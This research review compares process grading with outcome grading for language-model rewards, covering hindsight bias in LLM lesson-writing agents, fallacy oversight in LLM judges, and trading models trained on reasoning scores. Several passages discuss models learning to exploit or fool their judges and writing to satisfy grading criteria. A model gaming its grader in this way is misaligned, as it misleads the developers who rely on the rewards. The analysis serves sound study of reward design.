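*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step grader brings back the weakness that answer checkers were meant to remove. It replaces the grader with programs that check each step. These checks are harder to fool but cover only what a program can test.

### When step grading is worth its cost

Lightman and colleagues' controlled test gave each method the same number of solutions, but labelling every step costs more. Their human data contain about 11 step labels per solution, while a program can compare a final answer with a key at almost no cost. If a reliable key exists and the developer wants only right answers, money is usually better spent on more problems and attempts than on step labels. Uesato and colleagues' results support this, since grading only final answers gave nearly the same final-answer error as grading each step,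 with far less labelling.

Step labels are the better choice when there is no answer key. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks regulatory compliance in 12 steps, where step labelling needs 12 judgements and outcome labelling needs one. But an expert who has to judge the outcome without a key will probably read the steps anyway. Lightman and colleagues point out that deciding without a key whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. Step labels then take about as much work as outcome labels and carry more information.

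Step grading can also be worthwhile when an answer is easy to guess or when people will rely on the reasoning. The reward should still include the answer check, as it did when Ding and colleagues penalized flawed solutions and improved both accuracy and reasoning. The case for step grading in code is weaker so far. Extra tests directly catch wrong programs that would otherwise pass, and they don't require a grader that the model can learn to exploit.

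## Do language models judge by outcomes too?

Grading each step avoids rewarding lucky guesses only if the grades don't depend on how the attempt ended. The grader is now often a language model. Models also write lessons from an agent's past runs, which the agent reads before later ones. If a model rates the same decision higher after a success than after a failure, as Baron and Hershey's students did, its grades and lessons will depend partly on the luck that process evaluation is meant to remove.

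A related error, hindsight bias, affects people's estimates of how likely an outcome was. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises three psychology experiments in which people who learned an outcome came to see it as relatively inevitable. Hindsight bias can lead to outcome bias. For example, if a patient dies during surgery and the risk then seems to have been obvious, the decision to operate looks worse.

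### An experiment with assigned luck

Many agents learn from experience without changing their weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. After each run, a model writes a short lesson, and the program adds it to the prompt for later runs. ReasoningBank, a 2025 system of this kind, has one instruction for writing lessons after a success and another for after a failure. Nakayashiki tested whether chance in one outcome affects the next decision through such lessons.

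The study uses 256 invented situations in which an agent does a routine job, such as exporting sales records, with either of two tools that cost the same. A log records each tool's reliability over hundreds of runs. In one situation, the better tool succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2 to 83.8 per cent. In all 256 situations, the better tool would still be the better choice after one more run, whatever its result.

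Each trial had three steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned it either a success or a passing error.
2. A model read the script and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instruction for that result.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and one saved note, and named the tool it would call first in the next run.

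The note could be the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same run with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. The fresh session already had the log and the previous result, so the lesson gave it no new evidence. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers, and Nakayashiki had published the analysis plan before the first call. The figures show how often the models chose the worse tool, averaged over the 11 models:

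| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant note | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Better tool, failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Worse tool, succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

The news of a failure hardly mattered on its own. With an irrelevant note, the models abandoned the better tool in 0.4 per cent of cases, but with the lesson they did so in 11.6 per cent. To isolate the lesson's contribution, Nakayashiki subtracts the effect of the failure with an irrelevant note from its effect with the lesson:

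$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points},$$

with a 95 per cent interval from 9.7 to 12.6. In the sample situation, the worse tool succeeds 24 percentage points less often, so choosing it 11.6 per cent of the time would lower the average success rate of those runs by about 2.8 points.

The lesson had this effect only when the prompt also reported the failure. When the prompt reported a success instead, the same lesson led to the worse tool in only 0.2 per cent of cases. The advice in the lesson may have caused the switch, or the second mention of the failure may have been enough. A note that only recorded the failure would help separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

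### When a failure is a reason to switch

Half of the logs included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent, one-off events. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points with those logs and 18.1 points with logs that had no mention of independence.

Without that statement, a model might reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken. Suppose that a lasting fault would make the better tool in the sample certain to fail, and that otherwise it would succeed at its usual rate. Switching then pays if the probability of a lasting fault is above

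$$1 - \frac{145}{202} \approx 0.28.$$

The prompt gave little reason to think a fault was that likely, since it described both tools as operational and the log as stable for months. Still, Nakayashiki counts only the 4.2 points as clear error and treats the larger effect as a departure from the choice the log supports. Suspicion of an outage can't explain the whole difference, because the models that read an irrelevant note saw the same failure and the same log, and almost always stayed with the better tool.

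### Why did only bad luck carry over?

After a lucky success with the worse tool, the models chose it again in 0.4 per cent of cases with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with an irrelevant note. The lesson's estimated effect was 0.2 percentage points (interval −0.1 to 0.5). DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the clearest sign of an effect. It chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 situations with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

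This is the opposite of Otto's view that dumb luck does the most damage. It also differs from the pattern that *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) found in three open models asked to explain people's results. Those models tended to credit success to effort or ability and to blame failure on luck or a difficult task. A lesson writer with the same tendency would have dismissed the failure as bad luck.

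ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the writer has to work out why the run failed and propose ways to prevent it, preferably "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which presupposes that there is something to fix. After a success with the worse tool, hundreds of runs in the log still show that the other tool is better. The agent in the scripts also gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one, so the writer had no argument to repeat in a lesson from the lucky run. Nakayashiki didn't test these explanations separately.

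Some of the lessons were sensible advice for a different situation. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately try the other backup tool in the same run. In the next session, the model started a new run with the other tool, even though its explanation mentioned that failures were independent. Grok 4.7 described a tool's historical success rate as "a weak tie-break, not a health check". Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote after a similar failure that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the tool.

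The log may have kept the models from overrating a lucky success. Nakayashiki didn't test an agent that knows a tool only from one lucky success and has no other record to weigh against it. The result also doesn't carry over directly to training, because the experiment changed only the prompt, not the weights. Success conditioning has the opposite asymmetry, since it copies the lucky success and leaves the unlucky failure out of the data.

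### Changing the instructions

Nakayashiki tried two other ways of asking for a lesson. One added three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions. The writer had to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, was not to treat a single result as evidence about the decision, and could recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other used a single instruction after both successes and failures, and invited the writer to say if nothing needed to change. After a chance failure, the models chose the worse tool this often:

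| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with the three sentences | Lesson, single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
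| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

By the study's criteria, the first six models let the chance failure affect their later choices. The estimates for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were small but positive, and the last three models never chose the worse tool. Each model wrote the lessons it later read, so the table doesn't show whether the stronger performers wrote better lessons or read bad ones more critically.

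The single instruction clearly helped five of the six affected models, and the three sentences helped three. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction both used neutral wording and added the option of changing nothing, so either could explain the improvement. The study was also an easy test for both remedies, because none of its failures meant that a tool had become less reliable. An instruction that makes a model discount failures could also keep it from detecting a broken tool.

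Developers who already test an agent's memory for malicious instructions could still miss this problem. Kimi K3 never followed the bare order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 followed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers. Yet their own lessons moved both models towards that tool.

### Hindsight effects larger than people's

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023), an early study of models as judges, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. One concerned judgements of legal responsibility, and Nakayashiki reports that hindsight had much larger effects on the models than on people.

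Almeida and colleagues found that models tended to exaggerate human effects across the experiments, partly because their answers varied less. For example, if learning of a bad outcome moves the average rating by one point and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the same one-point change is an effect of 2 standard deviations. A model can therefore show a larger standardised effect than people do because it gives nearly the same biased answer every time, even if each answer is no more biased than a person's. This is still a problem for developers, because asking the same model repeatedly won't average the bias out.

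Those models are several generations old, and the newer evidence is less uniform. Nakayashiki cites 2026 work by Matsuura and others, who found that models' judgements of medical cases shifted when the models were given a patient's complete timeline. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes earlier findings on classic cognitive biases as mixed, varying with the model family and how researchers asked the question.

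That study's hindsight experiment compares a model's estimate of an event's probability before the outcome with its later attempt to reconstruct that estimate, with and without an instruction to ignore the outcome. The gap between the original estimate and the reconstruction measures hindsight bias, and comparing the two reconstructions shows whether the instruction reduces it. Separately, the model assesses the event in light of the outcome, which is a legitimate use of the evidence.

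### Does a right answer excuse a bad argument?

A language-model judge may overlook a flaw in a mathematical argument when the answer is right. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, call this fallacy oversight. It is one of 12 biases in CALM, their set of tests for language-model judges. Their example gives two arguments that 3.8 is greater than 3.11. The first is that 0.8 is greater than 0.11. The second is that 3.8 has fewer digits, but that rule would also make 3.1 greater than 3.25.

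In this test, a judge compares two correct answers to a mathematics or science question, one clearer than the other. A language model then rewrites one of them with broken reasoning but the same conclusion, and the judge compares them again. Ye and colleagues report that between 91.7 per cent (ChatGPT) and 98.5 per cent (Claude 3.5) of verdicts stayed the same, and they count a higher share as better. That makes sense only if the broken reasoning is in the answer the judge already considered worse, and a judge could then score perfectly without noticing it.

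In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reused CALM's material but put the fault in the clearer answer. This makes the less clear answer the better one, so the judge should change its verdict. They ran 500 such comparisons with each of seven language models. They also showed each judge the original pairs twice, to allow for verdicts that change by chance.

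| Judge | Verdicts changed, as they should be | Faults overlooked, adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 35 in 100 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 1 in 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 10 in 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 7 in 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93% | 4 in 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95% | 5 in 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 2 in 100 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the two 2024 judges, overlooked more than a third of the faults. Of the five 2026 judges, only Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate clearly above 5 in 100, the researchers' threshold for bias. The newer models were not consistently better than GPT-4o.

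Tone affected these judges more than bad logic did. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance among the 2026 judges. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole change.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The models missed between 1% and 12% of faults. Breaking an answer's reasoning lowered the probability that the typical model gave that answer by 83 percentage points. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive because training requires so many judgements. But when a developer uses the probability itself as a reward, an irrelevant feature can change the reward without changing the verdict.

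CALM's judges saw a whole argument that no longer worked next to a sound one. The judges tested by Taşaltı and colleagues assessed one solution at a time and seemed to do far worse, accepting more than 90 per cent of solutions with a wrong number in the middle. Training often requires a grade for each solution on its own, which CALM's comparisons don't test, so low fallacy oversight in a comparison is weak evidence that a judge will catch a lucky guess during training.

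A second model may not catch the bias either. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to identify the biases in judging tasks, the models recognised fallacy oversight in 52 and 46 per cent of cases respectively, compared with 100 per cent for inserted irrelevant details.

### Hiding the result from a model

Brownback and Kuhn's human judges responded more strongly to effort when they couldn't see the die roll. A result is harder to hide from a language model, which may have learned it in training. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to suggest trades as if it were September 2008. The prompt can omit the financial crash that followed, but the model's training data probably covers it.

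Removing names and dates doesn't completely solve the problem. *HindsightBench* cites evidence that the advantage persists when researchers anonymise the companies, and that trading agents' Sharpe ratios (average return relative to its variability) fell by half in the period after their training data ended. Telling models to forget doesn't reliably work either. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models often drew on later events even when the prompt set a cut-off date.

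In mathematics, a judge without the answer key may still work out the answer, so withholding the key doesn't guarantee that the judge grades the argument independently of its conclusion. For a decision under uncertainty, a developer can hide the result more reliably by using an event that happened after the judge's training data ended, or an invented case like Nakayashiki's.

Such cases could be used to test a model judge directly for outcome bias, as in Baron and Hershey's experiments. The developer would state the odds and ask the judge to grade the same decision in separate sessions, after a success, after a failure and with no result. Comparing the other grades with the one given without a result would show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it, which Aiyer and colleagues' study of people left open. Neither Nakayashiki's experiment, which records the next choice of tool,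 nor CALM, which compares arguments that reach the same answer, measures outcome bias directly.

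## Does grading the reasoning help when outcomes are random?

Trading is a hard test of process evaluation because an argument for buying a share can't be checked the way arithmetic can, and the return that follows is only weak evidence of whether the argument was good. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart. Half of the agents' 9,101 buying and selling decisions beat the American market index over the next five trading days.

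A rising market can also make an agent look skilled. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) separates what agents earned by choosing individual shares from what they gained by following the market or a broad style of investing. Nine of the ten agents it tested lost money on their choice of shares.

### How Trade-R1 scores a trade

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, trained a language model to pick shares from a daily news briefing. They worried that a model rewarded for returns alone would learn to buy whatever had risen during training and invent reasons for it, so they made the reward depend on the reasoning too. The model reads about 30,000 tokens of news along with a suggested investment style, such as looking for companies in recovery. It writes out its reasoning and names the shares to trade. Scoring then takes four steps:

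1. A program finds every mention of the chosen shares in the briefing and keeps the passages closest in meaning to the model's output. This cuts the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens.
2. A judge, the language model Doubao-seed-1.8, gives three scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether the evidence supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the evidence supports the decision. Their average is $s$.
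3. The program calculates $r$, the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus the market index and trading costs.
4. A formula combines $r$ and $s$, and GRPO compares the result with those of seven other attempts at the same task.

The judge doesn't see the return, which removes the most direct route for outcome bias. Sun and colleagues tried two formulas. The fixed version adds the reasoning score to the return:

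$$G = r + 2s.$$

The gated version uses the reasoning score to enlarge or shrink the return:

$$G = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a trade gains or loses 4 per cent, with $r$ in percentage points, and the judge gives its reasoning either 0.9 or 0.2:

| Trade | Return alone | Fixed | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, well argued | +4 | +5.8 | +5.6 |
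| Gain, poorly argued | +4 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| Loss, well argued | −4 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| Loss, poorly argued | −4 | −3.6 | −7.2 |

The gated formula needs a separate rule for losses. If the reward were $r \times s$, the well-argued loss would score −3.6 and the poorly argued one −0.8, so bad reasoning would reduce the penalty. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with $r \times s$, its reasoning scored 0.71 on profitable trades and 0.58 on losing ones. With the gated formula, the reasoning scored 0.97 on losing trades.

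### Luck that passes through the gate

Both formulas still give a well-argued trade a higher reward when it happens to win. Under the gated formula, the same decision scores 5.6 if the trade wins and −4.4 if it loses, a gap of 10 points, compared with 8 for the return alone.

Sun and colleagues argue that the gate suppresses noise. A lucky trade with worthless reasoning has an $s$ near 0, so the formula halves its reward and cuts the variance to a quarter. But this also halves any part of the return that came from skill. For well-argued trades, the multiplier of up to 1.5 enlarges the contributions of both luck and skill. The gate gives more weight to well-argued trades, which helps only if those trades do better on average.

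The unequal multipliers also favour risk. When $s$ is above 0.75, the formula counts gains more heavily than losses. Suppose one strategy loses 1 per cent per trade on average but gets a perfect reasoning score, while another gains 1 per cent and scores 0.7. Each trade ends 10 points above or below its strategy's average, with equal probability:

| Strategy | Possible returns | Average fixed reward | Average gated reward |
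|---|---|---|---|
| Loses money, $s = 1$ | +9 or −11 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Makes money, $s = 0.7$ | +11 or −9 | 2.4 | 0.75 |

The gated formula prefers the losing strategy, and no number of additional trades would correct this.

The gate also has less effect as the reasoning scores approach the maximum. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that when a reward multiplies a judge's score by a measure of success, the judge doesn't affect the ranking of attempts in a GRPO group if it gives them all the same score. Similarly, in *Trade-R1*, two attempts that both score 0.97 are ranked only by their returns. But when all eight attempts buy the same shares in the same proportions, their returns are identical, and only the reasoning scores separate them.

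### Results in China and the United States

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025. They tested it on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025. The figures are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Version | Return, Chinese shares | Reasoning score, Chinese shares | Return, US shares | Reasoning score, US shares |
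|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.6% (2.6) | 0.90 | 16.9% (4.0) | 0.77 |
| Trained on returns alone | 37.6% (1.8) | 0.44 | 12.6% (1.2) | 0.66 |
| Fixed formula | 39.4% (1.2) | 0.96 | 11.4% (2.8) | 0.76 |
| Gated formula | 37.8% (1.7) | 0.97 | 15.3% (4.3) | 0.78 |
| Market index | 17.9% | | 10.4% | |

Training on returns alone badly damaged the reasoning. For Chinese stocks, the proportion of hallucinated content rose from 1.9 to 22.5 per cent. The study's strongest result is that the gated formula earned about the same return without this damage.

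The judge that supplied the reward also appears to have produced the reported reasoning scores, since Sun and colleagues name no other. The rise from 0.90 to 0.97 may therefore partly show that the model learned to write what that judge scores highly. The fall to 0.44 is harder to explain this way, because training on returns alone gave the other model no incentive to raise or lower the judge's scores.

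The evidence for better trading is much weaker. On US shares, the untrained model earned more than every trained version. The gated version earned 2.7 points more than the version trained on returns alone (standard error about 2.0) and 1.6 points less than the untrained model (standard error about 2.6), so chance could account for either difference. These standard errors cover only variation between training runs, which all faced the same four months of market history, and the ranking might have been different over another four months. Adjusted for volatility, the index beat all four versions in both countries.

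Grading the reasoning with a poor judge may be worse than not grading it at all. When the judge read the whole briefing instead of the selected passages, the model's return on Chinese shares fell to 26.5 per cent, below the untrained model's. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step and leave open whether a longer run would teach the model to fool the judge.

### An earlier mixture

*Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already combined grades for reasoning with market results, but trained its 4-billion-parameter model in stages. The model first learned to organise an investment report, then to back each claim with a quotation and a source, and finally to choose one of five ratings from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The reward combined scores for structure, evidence and the decision.

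To reduce noise in the market part, they divided a share's returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days by its recent volatility and weighted the results 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Scaled returns of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.2, for example, give

$$0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times (-0.2) = 0.56.$$

The top 15 per cent of these values became "strong buy". Volatile shares therefore don't get extreme labels just for moving a lot, but unexpected news can still make a poor purchase count as correct.

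Luck also affected the examples of good reasoning. Xiao and colleagues had language models write reports supporting decisions that agreed with the market labels, so later prices helped determine which arguments the model imitated. In the last stage, they also trained the model on its own attempts that had correctly predicted the direction of the market move, which is success conditioning.

The full model's return averaged 5.0 per cent across five shares and an index fund, compared with 1.8 per cent for a version that only imitated examples and 1.5 per cent for one trained only by reinforcement learning. It beat both versions on all six. But the paper describes the test period, June to August 2024, as held out, even though the training data cover January 2024 to May 2025. The researchers also didn't train a version on market results alone, so the comparison doesn't show what grading the reasoning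 contributed.

The trading benchmarks published since then provide evidence on whether anyone can grade a trading decision without knowing how it turned out. However, they test other models and don't replicate either experiment.

### Sound or merely plausible?

Grading the reasoning corrects for luck only if the grader, without knowing the result, can tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. The three scores in *Trade-R1* are a narrower test, because an argument can quote its evidence accurately and lead logically to its decision but still rest on a false theory of what moves prices.

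Checking for consistency is still useful. *CLQT* (2026) found that trading agents often don't follow their own stated analysis, which is the fault the second score should detect. *Trade-R1* prints an output with a different fault. The model was asked to find struggling companies with new management and falling debt. It repeatedly writes that the briefing mentions neither change for its candidates, but still recommends buying five of them, on the guess that good earnings might reflect a recovery.

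In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested whether a panel of three language models could recognise bad investment reasoning without seeing returns. The panel gave 1,000 ordinary explanations an average of 4.35 out of 5, 50 confident but wrong ones 1.44, and 50 correct but very short ones 1.54. It marked down the planted errors, but it marked down brevity almost as much. A model trained on such grades would learn to write longer explanations, whether or not its decisions improved.

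Human graders can at least agree with one another. In *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), two people with a background in finance examined trades by 13 models in ten Chinese shares. They judged whether a model had ignored something important by using a list of key facts, compiled without seeing the model's report, its trade or later prices. They agreed on about 96 per cent of labels. In 73 per cent of the trading sessions they examined, the records showed a fault or were too incomplete to rule one out. The most profitable model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned 10.8 per cent, and 68 per cent of its sessions had such problems.

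It is less clear that the faulty trades were bad investments. When Liu and colleagues replayed the accounts without the trades flagged for deficient evidence, the average return rose by 8.9 percentage points. Removing the same number of trades at random raised it by 5.3 points on average, and 8.9 points was within the usual range for random removal. Removing the flagged trades did improve risk-adjusted returns more than random removal usually did. Even so, grades that people agree on may be only loosely related to profit.

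### The case for grading the process alone

Supporters of pure process grading can argue that returns are too noisy to reveal skill quickly. In the earlier example, detecting an edge of 1 per cent per trade took about 780 independent trades, whereas a grade is available at once. Adding the return to each reward brings back the luck that the grade was meant to remove. Hiding the result helped Brownback and Kuhn's human judges, and Chai and colleagues' forecasting model improved without outcomes in its reward.

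The best evidence in finance comes from the software company Intuit, where Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to advise businesses on raising their gross profit (*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 graded each recommendation on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether it cited a real figure from the accounts and whether it acknowledged the main risk. Advice that could seriously harm the business scored zero. The reward did not depend on actual profits.

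The researchers then checked the advice against the records of real businesses. A separate model matched each recommendation to one of 60 standard actions. For each action, the researchers compared later profit growth in businesses that had taken it with growth in businesses that had taken other actions, adjusting for differences between the two groups. They scored each recommendation by the average estimated effect of its action in comparable businesses.

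By this measure, the estimated lift in yearly profit growth rose from 0.0170 before training to 0.0228 after. The share of recommendations with a negative estimated effect fell from 19.4 to 15.5 per cent. The reward didn't include profits, so the model can't have learned to repeat lucky results. However, the businesses weren't assigned their actions at random, so the estimates may reflect differences between businesses that the adjustment missed. The check also excludes advice that matches no standard action.

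### The case for mixing in outcomes

The same study shows why a judge's grades can't be relied on alone. The untrained model ranked last of six on the judge's grades but second on estimated profit. Claude Opus 4.5, which supplied the grades, gave advice with a slightly negative estimated effect. Ben Shoham and colleagues warn that a high score from the judge used in training partly measures how well the training worked, and they rely mainly on the profit records for their comparison.

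A judge that never sees real outcomes can also approve a false theory indefinitely. Suppose it grades trades on the false theory that shares keep rising after analysts upgrade them. A model that cites every upgrade accurately and buys the shares would get full marks on each losing trade. Only returns can show that the theory is false. Chang and colleagues designed their test for the period before returns are available, but they still call returns the final arbiter. They also warn that agents may learn to write to satisfy published criteria.

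Pan and Liew (2026), in *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, provide a cautionary case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice decisions drawn from trading textbooks and market history, with written reasoning. Three other language models checked the answers, people settled the disputed ones, and profits played no part in the training. The model's accuracy on new questions rose from 58 to 82 per cent. Its trading results were much less even:

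| Market over 25 days | Return before training | Return after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 24.6% | 43.7% |
| Falling | −4.9% | −21.7% |
| Mixed | −1.0% | 0.9% |
| Average | 6.2% | 7.6% |

The trained model took larger positions, averaging 1.7 times its capital instead of 1.1. Its average return per unit of exposure fell from about 5.6 to 4.5 per cent. It had learned answers consistent with textbooks and other models, and nothing in its training penalised it for betting heavily on them in a falling market. Pan and Liew used imitation instead of a reward, but a reward based only on the same answers would not have penalised those bets either.

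The case for mixing outcomes with reasoning grades is therefore strong in principle, but it doesn't require rewarding each trade's result. A developer could grade individual trades without their returns, then use the average return of hundreds of similar trades to see which theories fail and which judges approve of them. The profit check by Ben Shoham and colleagues works much like this, because one business's lucky year has little effect on an average over many. However, they ran it only after training. Sun and colleagues didn't train a version on reasoning scores alone, so we can't tell from their experiment whether adding single returns to the grades helped or just added noise.
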